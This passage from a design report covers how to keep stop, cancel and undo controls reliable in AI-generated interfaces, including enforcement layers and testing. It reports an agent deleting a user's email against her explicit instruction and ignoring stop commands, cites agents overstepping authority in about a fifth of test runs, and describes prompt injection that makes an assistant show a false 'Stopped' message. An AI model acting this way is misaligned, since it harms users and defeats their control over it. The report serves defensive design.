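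The most serious difficulty is that the system a user wants to stop has to interpret the request. An OpenClaw agent deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. Her only confirmation control was that instruction, a sentence in the conversation. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records her explanation that the agent lost it during context compaction, in which a system shortens a long conversation to fit the model's working memory.

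Her attempts to stop it also depended on words. In the screenshot that Willison (2026) reproduces, she asks, "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing", a natural reaction to alarming behaviour that doesn't include the word "stop". Her explicit commands to stop failed too, and it stopped only after she "killed all the processes on the host", according to her message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

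That same week, OpenClaw (2026) expanded its list of fixed stop commands to include "stop agent", "please stop" and equivalents in languages including Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Japanese. The program also began to accept "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" with the exclamation marks. A command works only if it is the entire message. "Stop, that's the wrong inbox" would not match, so the model would have to interpret it.

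A fixed phrase of this kind works like a button. It has one meaning, the program recognises it without using the model to interpret it, and people have to know which one to use. Such a phrase is a good stop command as long as a visible button does the same thing.

Instructions that do reach the model are less dependable. SmarterArticles reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2 per cent of test runs. The study measured overstepping in general, not disobedience to "stop", so it doesn't show how often a spoken stop would fail. But a failure rate near that would be unacceptable for an emergency control. Occasional misunderstandings matter much less for a detailed undo request, where the user can check a preview before anything happens, and language may well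 be the best tool for it.

### The crowded screen

Fixed controls can accumulate because each one has a good argument behind it and no team wants to be responsible for removing something like the privacy link. After a few years, the generated panel could be surrounded by buttons, leaving the user with the old interface and less room for the content. Maes raised the same problem in a debate with Shneiderman, warning that designers could not keep adding sliders and buttons.

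With the constants from the worked example, adding eight fixed controls to a panel of four would raise a newcomer's search time from 0.62 to 1.26 seconds. The harm would be greater on a phone, where the extra buttons would also push content off the screen.

A control can have a fixed place without always being visible. "Stop" needs to appear only while the assistant is working, and a confirmation only before an action with serious consequences. Subscriptions, privacy, human help and the switch for turning generated interfaces on or off can share one menu. Only the history and the menu button then need to stay on the screen, with a space reserved for "Stop". People have to open the menu to see what it contains, so its entries need plain names, such as "Subscriptions" and "What the assistant remembers", and should not be buried in further menus.

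The criteria also give designers a reason to leave some controls out of the permanent set. Export, sharing and colour themes are useful, but users can ask for them, a delay in getting them rarely hurts anyone, and the operator usually has no reason to hide them.

People need different controls, however, and a set chosen for everyone will leave something out. A user with a tremor may need a larger "Back" button on every screen, and someone on a tight budget may want the running total always in view. The application could let each person pin one or two controls of their own to the frame. Pinning would be a good addition to the fixed set, but some people will never set it up properly, as with Findlater and McGrenere's adaptable menu, so "Stop" should not depend on pinning.

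## How can a persistent control be specified and enforced?

Some part of the system has to implement a rule such as "keep Stop beside the message box", and the choice of part determines how the rule can fail. An instruction in the prompt makes the model more likely to draw a stop button. Code in the host frame draws the button whatever the model does. The rule can also be built into the component catalogue or the renderer (the program that turns a panel's description into a screen), which sit between the prompt and the host frame.

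| Where the rule lives | What it guarantees | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training and written principles | Nothing about a particular panel, though the model may behave better in situations nobody planned for | The model misjudges a case or does not behave as its developers intended |
| Prompt | Nothing certain, though the model will usually comply | The instruction drops out of a long conversation, or another one outweighs it |
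| Component catalogue | Panels contain only known parts with permitted kinds of value | The model omits an optional part or pairs a label with the wrong action |
| Renderer | Every panel passes the checks that its programmers wrote | Nobody wrote the check, someone turned it off, or the panel is free code that the renderer can't interpret |
| Host frame | The control is on the screen in the same place, whatever the model produces | The company removes it, connects it to the wrong process, or lets a panel imitate it |

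The methods in the lower rows give stronger guarantees but cover less. No company can put every useful rule in its host frame, so the methods in the upper rows still matter.

### Written principles and prompts

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document that describes how their models should behave, and both use it in training. The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, follows five values, according to the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of these values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

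*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, under OpenAI's Model Spec, models must support attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down, and must not get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden step. They also should not treat a prediction of a user's decision as the decision itself. A model that left out "Cancel" because it expected the user to go ahead would arguably break that rule. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) adds that a model must not say it has deleted something unless it knows it has. An agent that pays bills automatically should also ask first if the bank details have changed.

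A designer could reasonably infer from this that a model should not display a "Cancel" button that does not work. But these principles cover the model's conduct, and following them does not ensure that a particular button appears on the screen.

The Spec also ranks instructions. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) put its own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and Mowshowitz finds this order essentially unchanged. If a travel company tells the model to keep panels short and a user asks for a cancel button in every one, the model normally follows the company's instruction. OpenAI gives developers this latitude because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose customers to competitors. Competition protects a subscription's cancel button less than it protects most features, because people choose a service before they need to leave it.

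Users can now explicitly waive the principle that OpenAI's model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions. Previously, nobody outside OpenAI could override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but cites an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies more on explaining values than on listing rules. Under it, companies that build on Claude may limit what it does but may not turn it against users. For example, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. A travel assistant told not to handle cancellations should therefore tell a user who asks about cancelling that it can't help with that. This would help someone looking for a missing cancel button, but only after they asked.

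Training on such principles is most useful in situations no programmer foresaw. It is a poor way to guarantee that a particular button appears in every panel. KIberblick points out that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

A company can write a more specific prompt, such as "Every panel after a purchase must include a cancel button", and a capable model will nearly always include it. But even rare omissions add up when the interface is redrawn many times in a conversation. An instruction the user typed can also be lost, as Summer Yue's was when OpenClaw shortened her conversation. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT also shortens very long conversations, and that users may not know which parts the model can still access.

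### From message to screen in A2UI

With a component catalogue, a program can check the model's output before anyone sees it. Google's A2UI format works this way. *Introducing A2UI* explains that agents from different companies increasingly work together without sharing memory or tools, so one company's application has to display what another's agent produces. On the weekend trip, the hotel's agent might send a room picker to the user's assistant. A2UI messages contain no program code, so the assistant does not have to run anything the hotel wrote.

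The version 1.0 specification from A2UI (2025), a release candidate, describes the format in detail. A panel goes through these steps:

1. When a session starts, the renderer tells the agent which catalogues it supports. The agent's software adds the definitions of the components to the model's prompt, along with any written advice in the catalogue.
2. The agent sends a message called createSurface, which opens a panel, gives it an identifier and usually names a default catalogue.
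3. A message called updateComponents lists the parts of the panel. Each part has an identifier and a type, such as Text or Button, and a container lists the identifiers of the parts inside it. One part, called "root", holds all the others.
4. A message called updateDataModel supplies values such as the train fare. The agent can later change the fare without sending the parts again.
5. Software on the agent's side checks the messages against the catalogue. The renderer also looks up each component and does not draw one that it can't match to a catalogue.
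6. The renderer draws each part with the application's own code, so a button looks and responds like the application's other buttons.
7. When the user presses a button, the renderer either runs a function from the catalogue or sends the agent an event with a name and some data. The agent replies with further updates or deletes the panel.

The check is necessary because the definitions in the prompt only guide the model. According to the A2UI version 0.9 specification, software has to find mistakes after the model has written its messages, then repair them or ask the model to try again. Genkit, a framework for building AI applications, logs and drops invalid messages by default, as described in its documentation, *Generative UI (A2UI)*. Developers can instead turn the check off or have the program raise an error.

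### Why a valid panel can lack a cancel button

A2UI's *Catalogs* gives the example of a card that shows a flight. The card's definition includes a flight number, a fare and a list of buttons, but requires only the component's type and the flight number. A check against the catalogue rejects a component type that the model has invented, such as "InstantRefund", but accepts a flight card without any buttons. Even if the list of buttons were compulsory, a list containing only "Share" would pass. Version 1.0 also lets a catalogue restrict which parts may go inside which others, but that limits where a cancel button can appear and does not require one.

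A2UI's standard button also keeps the label separate from the action. In the specification's example of a contact form, one component holds the words "Send Message", and the button refers to that component by its identifier. The button's event has its own name, "submitContactForm". A model could therefore label a button "Cancel" when its event only closes the panel, and the A2UI message would still be valid.

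A button can also have a separate name for screen readers. In A2UI's example, a button shows "Submit" but a screen reader announces it as "Send Form". This is useful when the visible label is too short to make sense by itself, but it also means a sighted user and a blind user could get contradictory descriptions of the same button.

A cancel button can also fail to reach the screen. The renderer starts drawing as soon as it has the root component, and it can show a placeholder for a missing part or skip it. If the software drops an invalid message that contained the cancel button, the rest of the panel may still appear, including a working "Confirm" button.

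Developers can close most of these gaps by locking the label, the action and the name a screen reader announces in one "paid booking" component, which accepts only a booking number from the model. The model could still leave the component out, so the renderer would also need a rule, such as comparing the panel with the company's own record of purchases after every update and adding the component for any booking that lacks one.

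An A2UI catalogue can also mark a function as one that runs only when the user has just pressed something, which prevents the agent from calling it remotely. A2UI applies this to opening web links. A developer could protect a "buy" function in the same way, so that redrawing a panel never triggered a purchase. But the model might attach the function to a button labelled "See breakfast times", so the function should accept presses only from a component with a fixed label. The protection also would not help if the agent can buy the ticket through another tool without using the screen.

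### Isolation in MCP Apps and ChatGPT plugins

When a panel arrives as a complete web page, the application has no list of components to check, so it has to restrict what the page can do. MCP Apps, an extension of the Model Context Protocol, does this for panels from outside services. According to the protocol's documentation, a service registers a tool together with the address of a page. When the model calls the tool, the chat application fetches the page, shows it in a sandboxed iframe and passes it the tool's results. An iframe is a web page embedded in another, and the sandbox restricts its code's access to the surrounding page. According to the protocol's guide to building these apps, the service has to request extras such as microphone access and list the outside addresses from which the page loads material.

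The sandbox is mandatory, and all messages between the page and the application go through a channel the application can log. Other safeguards in the Model Context Protocol proposal for the extension are optional. The application can review the page before showing it and ask for the user's approval when the page tries to call a tool. Without that approval, pressing "See breakfast times" could still make a booking, because the sandbox has no information about what a button is supposed to do.

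Reviewers can inspect pages in advance because developers have already written them. If a model codes the page when the user asks for it, as in Gemini's dynamic view, nobody can inspect it beforehand. The sandbox protects the host frame in both cases.

OpenAI's *UI guidelines* for ChatGPT plugins similarly separate the plugin's controls from the application's. When a plugin fills the screen, ChatGPT keeps its own close button and message box in view, so the user can still leave or type a request. A plugin's card should not duplicate ChatGPT's own features and should have at most two main buttons. The guidelines contain no rule about cancel or undo. If a booking card already has "Confirm" and "Change train", adding "Cancel" would mean dropping one of them or breaking the two-button rule.

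### Protected areas in browsers, Windows and cockpits

Web browsers have long had to protect their controls from untrusted pages. The back button, the address bar and the button that closes a tab are all outside the page, where its code cannot draw. Browser makers also had to restrict what pages could do. A page could once open a window with no address bar, which made fakes more convincing. It could also set the text of the warning that appears when someone tries to leave, but scammers used this to frighten people into staying, so browsers now use their own wording. A page can still request the full screen, but the browser announces the change and lets the user exit with the Escape key.

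A secure attention key reserves a key combination for the system instead of an area of the screen. Windows handles Ctrl+Alt+Delete itself and does not pass it to ordinary applications. Some organisations require people to press it before they sign in. A malicious program can copy the sign-in screen exactly, but pressing the keys brings up the real one. A fake screen that simply asks for a password will still fool anyone who forgets to press the keys first.

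Cockpit displays offer a precedent for the component catalogue. Under ARINC 661, an aviation standard first published in 2001, the display system has a library of widgets, such as buttons and labels, and does all the drawing. Separate applications, such as those for flight management or fuel, send the display system new values and receive the pilot's actions. Each application has its own layers, and the display system controls which layers are visible.

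This is much like the division between agent and renderer in A2UI. But an aircraft loads its widget layout from files that engineers have already checked. In flight, the applications mostly change values, such as a number or whether a button is active, while an A2UI agent can send a new layout with every message. Cockpit displays therefore support the case for a shared widget library, but pilots can count on finding a particular control because someone approved the layout beforehand. A generative interface lacks that approval, so it needs another way to keep controls where users expect them.

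### When a panel imitates the host

A panel in the generated region cannot remove the real stop button, but it can draw another one. This may happen by accident, because a model trained on many existing interfaces may add a stop icon to a progress bar simply because such icons are common. An attacker may also cause it by hiding instructions in a web page that the assistant reads, telling it to display "Stopped. No purchases made" while the purchase continues. A panel that fills the screen could draw an entire fake host frame, much as phishing sites already show pictures of browser windows with fake address bars.

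Designing panels to match the application makes imitation easier. OpenAI asks plugin developers to use ChatGPT's fonts and colours, and version 1.0 of A2UI leaves styling to the application. This makes the product more consistent but gives users fewer clues about who drew each part of the interface.

The usual defence is a boundary the panel cannot cross and a label showing where it came from. ChatGPT adds each plugin's name and logo itself, so a plugin cannot omit them. Labels help people who look at them, but many do not. In 2007, Stuart Schechter and colleagues removed a picture that online banking customers used to check that a sign-in page was genuine, and most participants entered their passwords anyway.

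The application can also reserve certain words. For example, the renderer could reject any generated button called "Stop" unless it triggers the real stop function. With a catalogue this is a simple check, although "Halt" or a picture of the word might get through. With free code, the application would have to inspect the finished screen, perhaps using a second model, which would mean relying on a model's judgement again.

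Another approach is to make the copy work. The catalogue could include a stop component that always calls the host frame's own stop function, so pressing it does what the user expects. The original stays where it was, as in a split interface.

A physical button is harder to fake than anything on the screen, which makes it useful for the most serious actions. On recent iPhones, users approve an Apple Pay payment by pressing the side button twice, and an app cannot press it for them.

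### A specification for "Stop"

A specification for the trip assistant's stop button can combine several of these ideas. It relies on a gate, an ordinary program that every action must pass through before it leaves the assistant. An action is any request that could book, pay for, cancel or disclose something. The user gives the assistant permission to act, and the gate keeps the record of that permission.

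| Property | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Presence | The host frame shows the button whenever the assistant has permission to act, on every device where the trip is open |
| Label | The button and its name for screen readers are always "Stop", in the user's language, and it always means that the assistant will start nothing new |
| Place | The button is directly to the right of the message box, nothing can cover it, and it keeps its place in the keyboard and screen reader order |
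| Time to take effect | Within one second of the press, the gate stops letting actions through, and it stays closed until the user presses "Resume" |
| Independence from the model | The press goes straight to the gate, and nothing the model writes or draws can hide, disable or reverse it |
| Behaviour when the model fails | The button stays in place and works if the model freezes or crashes |

The presence rule uses the gate's record because the model's report of its own activity may be wrong. A button that appeared only while the model reported that it was busy could disappear if the model crashed after requesting three bookings.

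The one-second limit is a design choice, and a company might want a shorter one. It has to hold even when the user's phone loses its connection. Each open device could therefore send the gate a permit several times a second, with each permit expiring one second after the device issues it. The gate would allow an action only if it held a current permit from every open device. Pressing "Stop" would send a message to the gate and stop that device from issuing permits. If the message got lost, the gate would still close when the device's last permit expired, provided the clocks on the device and the gate agreed.

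The drawback of this arrangement is that purchases would pause whenever a connection dropped, and a laptop with a flat battery would hold everything up until the user removed the laptop from the trip. For a few expensive bookings, a pause is probably better than a purchase the user can't stop.

"Resume" also needs a precise definition. The gate should discard the actions it blocked, so that pressing "Resume" does not trigger old purchases. To book the hotel after that, the assistant has to propose the booking again.

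### The same rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how things change over time. Engineers use it because ordinary sentences such as "the button must always work" are too imprecise. It builds on simple statements that are either true or false at any given moment.

| Letter | Statement |
| --- | --- |
| p | The assistant has permission to act |
| v | Every open device shows a working "Stop" button, correctly labelled and in its place |
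| s | The user presses "Stop" |
| r | The user presses "Resume" |
| a | An action passes the gate |
| c | The gate has a current permit from every open device |
| f | The generated region shows a control called "Stop" that does something else |

Six symbols connect the statements. The arrow → means "if the left side is true, so is the right", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The square □ means "at every moment from now on". The diamond ◇≤1 means "at some moment within the next second". The formula X W Y means that X stays true until Y becomes true, or forever if Y never does.

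| Rule | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Presence, label and place | □(p → v) |
| Time to take effect | □(s → ◇≤1(¬a W r)) |
| Conditions for acting | □(a → (p ∧ c)) |
| No imitation | □¬f |

In the timing formula, ¬a W r means that no action passes the gate until the user presses "Resume". ◇≤1 means that this state must begin within one second. The rest of the formula applies the requirement to every press of "Stop".

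Two of the rules together also ensure that no action can pass while an open device lacks a working stop button. An action can pass only if the assistant has permission, and whenever it has permission, every open device shows a working stop button.

Independence from the model has no separate formula because it concerns the situations in which the other formulas must hold. A system satisfies a formula only if the formula is true in every possible run, and those runs must include ones in which the model generates a meaningless interface, fails to respond to the user, outputs a purchase proposal every tenth of a second or produces nothing. If engineers can prove the timing rule only by assuming that the model works as intended, the stop button depends on the model.

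The gate can enforce the rules about timing and acting because every action passes through it. Whether the control is present depends on the host frame's code, which testers can check before release. The rule against imitation is the hardest to guarantee because no program can recognise every possible picture of a stop button.

An assistant that never booked anything would satisfy all four formulas, so a company also needs ordinary requirements for getting the trip booked. The formulas also don't reverse anything that has already happened. Suppose the user presses "Stop" just after the assistant has sent the request for the train tickets. The gate can't recall the request, so the host frame shows "Stopped. Checking whether your train was booked". Three seconds later, the model draws a progress bar labelled "Booking your hotel" and requests the room. The gate blocks the request, but the progress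 bar remains directly above the host frame's message, which contradicts it. The message is correct, and the user needs to be able to see that it came from the host frame.

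## How can designers test that the controls persist?

If a designer presses "Cancel" in a booking panel and the booking ends, that tests only one panel, and the next user will get a different one. Designers need to test the range of screens a model might produce, accounting for how often it produces each, and the sequences in which one screen replaces another. They can only test a sample of these screens and sequences, so the results give an estimate of how often the controls fail.

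A model that does well on single screens can still do badly over a sequence. *EvoGenUI-Bench* (Peng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) had eight models build 150 interfaces and revise each one four times as a user asked for changes. A screen passed only if it met the new request, kept whatever the user still wanted from earlier, and matched what the assistant said about it. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed on 74.9 per cent of the screens, but all five screens passed in only 37.3 per cent of the tasks. In tasks that read or changed outside data, as a booking does, the figures were 61.2 and 20 per cent. These results include faults other than lost controls. Newer models may do better, but any model that makes occasional mistakes is less likely to get all five screens right than a single one.

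### Random actions and stated rules

In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that must always hold, and a program tries random actions until it finds a case that breaks the rule. *Quickstrom* (O'Connor and Wickström, 2022) describes a tool that does this for web pages. An ordinary test script lists particular clicks and the result that should follow. It can check that "Cancel" leads back to the main menu, but not that a disabled menu always becomes enabled again, because the script follows only one path.

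In one example, Quickstrom tests a three-minute egg timer with one button that switches between "start" and "stop". The specification lists what Quickstrom may do (press start, press stop or wait) and which changes may follow. For instance, pressing stop must stop a running timer. Quickstrom repeatedly chooses an allowed action at random, reads the page and checks the result against the specification.

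The rules use a form of temporal logic in which "always" covers an endless future, but a test has to end. Quickstrom therefore sets a minimum test length for each rule, such as 400 states for the egg timer. A single counterexample proves that an "always" rule is broken, but no finite test can disprove "the timer will eventually stop", because the timer might stop just after the test ends. A test can catch a missed deadline, which is a good reason to give a stop button one, as in the one-second rule for the trip assistant.

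O'Connor and Wickström tested 43 versions of the same to-do list and found faults in 20. In the most common fault, found in four versions, switching filters or removing the last item erased text the user had typed but not saved. Another fault appeared only after someone created an item, opened it for editing, erased the text and pressed Enter. The item seemed to be gone, but "Toggle all" brought it back. With a minimum of 100 states, testing a version without faults took about 42 seconds. Longer tests found more of the rare faults, with diminishing returns.

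For the weekend trip, the random actions could include asking for a later train, asking about breakfast, confirming, cancelling and reloading the page. One rule would be that every panel showing a paid booking has a control for cancelling that booking. The egg-timer test finds its button by an identifier in the page's code, but a model may change that identifier with every redraw. A test of generated panels would instead have to search for the control's label or the name that a screen reader announces, which is easier if the specification fixes both.

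### Rules from hospital equipment

Designers can adapt some of their rules from existing ones. *Verification templates for the analysis of user interface software design* (Harrison, Masci and Campos, 2019) presents general rules for medical devices and applies them to an infusion pump, which delivers fluids or medicines into a patient's vein. The examples in the table adapt these rules to the trip.

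| Template | What it requires | Example from the trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversibility | A second action restores what the first one changed | "Undo" brings back a deleted museum visit |
| Consistency | An action has the same kind of effect throughout | "Cancel" ends the booking in every panel |
| Visibility | The display matches the system's actual state | The panel shows "Paid" only if the seller has the money |
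| Feedback | The user can see important changes | A new train fare appears before the user confirms |
| Universality | Certain items always appear together | A paid booking always comes with its cancel control |

In simplified form, the reversibility rule is:

filter(b(a(s))) = filter(s)

Here, s is the device's state, a is an action, and b is the action that should reverse it. The filter selects the details that matter. In the trip assistant, it could select the itinerary and ignore the colours and layout, so an undo would pass even if the panel looked different afterwards. Another condition, called a guard, limits the rule to states where it should apply.

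The pump broke this rule. If a nurse pressed "up" and then "down" at 99.9, the value became 99, although the second press should have restored 99.9. Later versions of the software fixed this. Harrison and colleagues found the fault with a theorem prover, a program that helps people construct mathematical proofs. Unlike random testing, a proof covers every state of the model being checked.

The proof applies only to that model, though. Harrison and colleagues built their model by hand from the pump's manual, a simulation and the device itself. They also had to decide which counterexamples were harmless, such as a "locked" message that disappeared by itself, and exclude them through the guard. Every exclusion narrows what the proof guarantees. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025) continues this kind of work with a syringe driver, whose controls are also known in advance.

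Nobody can build such a model of a panel that an AI hasn't written yet. But the host frame, the gate that stops actions and the record of bookings are ordinary programs, so engineers could try to prove that those parts follow the rules. They can test the generated region with random tests that use the same templates as rules.

### Changing only the wording

Users who want the same thing will word their requests differently. *Code Roulette* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that even typos, synonyms and paraphrases can change the code a model writes. A paired test checks whether these variations also change the controls. The tester writes two versions of a request, such as "Find me a later train" and "any chance of a latter train??", and generates a panel from each. The itineraries may look different, but the persistent controls should have the same labels, effects and positions.

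This is a form of metamorphic testing, which checks whether outputs relate to each other as expected when there is no single correct output. *Design Creativity Bench* (2026) applies the method to generated designs by editing a design step by step towards a reference and checking that the similarity score rises each time. In a paired test of controls, the expected result is no change.

Models can give different answers to identical prompts, so a single mismatch doesn't show that the wording caused it. Suppose a tester tries 500 pairs of prompts, each with a carefully worded version and a misspelt one. In four pairs, "Cancel" is missing only from the carefully worded version's result, and in 16 it is missing only from the misspelt version's. If the wording made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1 per cent of the time. That would be good evidence that people who make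 typing mistakes lose the button more often.

Testers can also compare the panels generated from requests in different languages, or from a polite request and an angry one. They can also keep the user's words the same and change the operator's instructions. This test would be worthwhile because ordinary business goals led to more deceptive designs in the audit of shopping components. Quickstrom can't express these comparisons because each of its rules concerns a single run, so a tester would need a separate program to compare the two panels.

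### Checking the booking as well as the button

A test of a "Cancel" button has to check the seller's records to confirm that the booking was cancelled. A button that leaves the booking in place can pass every test that looks only at the screen, especially if the panel then displays "Booking cancelled".

Designers can test the controls with a dummy train company that accepts test bookings and refunds. A test program presses "Cancel", then reads the company's record to confirm that the train booking has ended and that the assistant requested only one refund. It also checks that the hotel booking is unchanged and that the panel's message matches the record. It then reloads the panel and checks again, in case the booking comes back as the deleted to-do item did.

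The dummy company should sometimes reply late, refuse a refund or lose the connection. O'Connor and Wickström suggest adding simulated network faults to Quickstrom for similar reasons. The test should press "Stop" at random moments, including while the model is frozen, and count any actions that still occur afterwards.

*Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) notes that fixed rules and AI-assigned scores are poorly suited to measuring how a page works when people use it. Recent benchmarks therefore use AI agents that operate the page as a person would.

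### How much the checker misses

*GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such agents find faults. The researchers planted 95 faults, based on patterns from real bug fixes, in 20 web apps. Some made a control do nothing, and others appeared only on a later screen. The agents received a running app and a general instruction to explore it and report anything wrong. The best, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, found 72.6 per cent of the faults, and the weakest found 6.3 per cent. The best agent reached nearly all the faulty parts, but agents often failed to trigger a fault or to recognise that the result was wrong. An agent testing the trip assistant would have an easier task if its instructions stated what "Cancel" must do.

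Detectors of dark patterns make errors too. Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases it finds. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high. *AidUI* (2023) describes a detector that needs only a screenshot. *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns* (2024) gives figures for UIGuard, which combines image and text analysis. The agent that Sun and colleagues used on data broker websites carries out a whole process, such as finding out how to request one's personal data.

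| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AidUI | 66% | 67% | 65% |
| UIGuard | 82% | 77% | 79% |
| Sun and colleagues' agent | 88.0% | 74.4% | 80.7% |

The table does not rank the detectors because they were evaluated on different tests. *Why is the User Interface a Dark Pattern?* (2024) reports an F1 score of 96.6 per cent for a classifier that reads only the text of shopping sites. If a cancel button is missing, however, such a classifier has no button text to read.

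Sun and colleagues' agent was weakest at finding hidden information, the kind of problem that matters most here. It found only 40.5 per cent of those cases, compared with 90.9 per cent of the cases where a site added unnecessary steps. These figures exclude the 13 per cent of processes in the test sample that the agent failed to complete. The human labels were also uncertain. The two annotators' agreement score was 0.52 at first and 0.74 after they discussed their differences (1 would be perfect).

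False alarms become a bigger problem when faults are rare. Judging by Sun and colleagues' figures, their agent wrongly flagged about 6 per cent of the cases without a dark pattern. If 100 of 10,000 panels had a dark pattern, an agent with the same error rates would find about 74 of them and wrongly flag nearly 600 of the others. Almost nine in ten of its alarms would be false, so a person would have to review the alarms.

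*Automated detection of dark patterns in cookie banners* (2022) reports a negative result and argues that better automation also requires a more precise concept of dark patterns. Designers can avoid some of this difficulty when testing a persistent control, because they can check whether pressing "Cancel" ended the booking without having to judge whether a panel manipulates people.

Designers can measure what their checker misses by creating faults on purpose. *GUIPilot* (2025) describes experiments that delete, add or swap about 5 per cent of the elements on a screen and test whether a checker detects the changes. For the trip, a designer could take 300 good panels, delete "Cancel" from 100, rename it in another 100 and disconnect it from the booking system in the rest. A checker that looks only at the screen would miss the last group.

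The checker should also accept harmless changes. *WebPageBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use websites, includes 87 variants of 25 tasks, and 82 of the variants change exactly one control. For example, a hotel search may show its calendar in a different form while the task stays the same. Testing the checker on similar variants of the booking panel would show whether it flags any panel that looks unfamiliar.

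### What GUIDE's score measures

*GUIDE* instead scores how well a generated screen matches a designer's intent. Its scorer converts each screenshot into a list of numbers that represents its visual style, then measures how close a new screen's numbers are to the average for the reference screens. The system generates eight versions of a screen and picks the one with the highest score.

The researchers compared the scorer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which saw the reference screens and chose the better match from each pair of candidates. Luna correctly identified the screen from the same app in 94.7 per cent of cases, against 91.3 per cent for the scorer. The scorer did better on finer distinctions, rating an original screen above an AI reconstruction in 82.4 per cent of cases and correctly ranking screens partly restyled after another app in 72.7 per cent.

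Twelve interface designers then used *GUIDE* for two hours each, selecting and editing generated screens so that the system could learn from their changes. In blind comparisons, they chose the adapted system's screens over the original's 61.5 per cent of the time. Eight preferred the adapted system overall, one preferred the original and three were evenly split. Some wanted to state lasting guidelines in advance instead of correcting the same problem repeatedly.

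These results are good evidence that the system can learn a designer's style, but they don't show that users can control what it generates. The scorer takes only a picture as input, so it can't check whether a button works. The researchers also cropped the app screenshots used in training and testing, removing the top and bottom 10 per cent, where navigation controls often are. If the reference screens hide the option to leave a subscription, a new screen that hides it in the same style could score well. A company could use a scorer like this to check the look of its panels, but it would need separate tests for "Stop" and "Cancel".

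### How many screens are enough?

Suppose a tester generates 300 panels independently and every one passes. The failure rate could still be above zero. If a fraction p of panels fail, the chance of seeing no failures in n panels is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. It is roughly 3 divided by the number of panels, or about 1 per cent for 300 panels.

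Even at a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, someone who sees 200 screens has a 63 per cent chance of meeting at least one failure (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). At that rate, the test of 300 panels would have a 22 per cent chance of finding no failures.

| Panels tested without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 200 screens at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 86% |
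| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 1% |

The table assumes that the checker catches every failure. If it catches only 72.6 per cent, like the best agent in Wang and colleagues' test, 300 clean results leave an upper bound of about 1.4 per cent on the failure rate. If it catches 40.5 per cent, the bound is about 2.5 per cent. The bounds also apply only to the model version and mix of requests tested, so a test with no refund requests gives little evidence about refund panels.

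These numbers strengthen the case for putting the most important controls in the host frame. Even a test of 60,000 panels with no failures can't rule out an occasional missing button, and the company would have to repeat it after every model update.

### When failures come in groups

The calculations also assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely. This is often untrue of screens in the same conversation, because the model may build each panel from the previous one and carry a fault forward. Peng and colleagues' results show failures clustering within tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 completed all five screens in 37.3 per cent of tasks, compared with the 23.4 per cent expected if its passes had been independent. The researchers suggest that this may be because some tasks were harder than others.

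Clustering means that 300 screens provide less information than 300 independent tests. In the extreme case, all ten screens in a conversation pass or fail together, so 300 screens from 30 conversations give only 30 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 to 9.5 per cent. For less extreme cases, statisticians often divide the number of screens by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of screens per conversation and ρ measures how similar their results are. With ten screens per conversation and ρ at 0.5, 300 screens count as about 55, which gives a bound of roughly 5 per cent. This is an approximation, especially when there are no failures from which to estimate ρ. It is simpler to start a new conversation for each test and count conversations instead of screens.

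When failures cluster in particular conversations, fewer users encounter them, but those who do are affected more severely. If 0.5 per cent of screens fail independently, a user who sees 200 screens, ten in each of 20 conversations, has a 63 per cent chance of encountering a failure. If failures always affect whole conversations, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, but a user who encounters one has no working button for the entire conversation, and redrawing the panel won't help.

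Failures may also be concentrated among certain users. If the button disappears whenever someone writes in a particular language or uses a particular screen reader, the average success rate can be high even though those people never see the button. Testers should therefore report results separately for such groups.

### A user study of the weekend trip

Automated tests can show that a control is present and works, but not that people can find it. To test that, an experiment could randomly assign people to one of two versions of the trip assistant. In the fixed-frame version, the "Stop" control, the history with its undo controls and the list of renewals stay in the host frame. In the full-regeneration version, the model redraws the same controls in every panel and may move or rename them.

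Both groups should see the same trip content, generated in advance, so that neither gets better answers. All the controls should be present and working in both versions. Otherwise the results would mostly reflect the effect of missing or broken controls. Each person should use only one version, because habits learned with one could affect how they use the other. To give participants a reason to avoid mistakes, designers could pay them a bonus that shrinks with each unwanted purchase.

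| Measure | Task | Scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to stop | The assistant unexpectedly starts booking a second hotel room | Time from the first visible sign until the assistant can take no new action |
| Wrong presses | The same task | Number of other controls pressed before the one that stops it |
| Success at undo | After one, three or six regenerations, participants learn that they booked the wrong weekend | The sellers' records show the right changes, and the museum plan remains |
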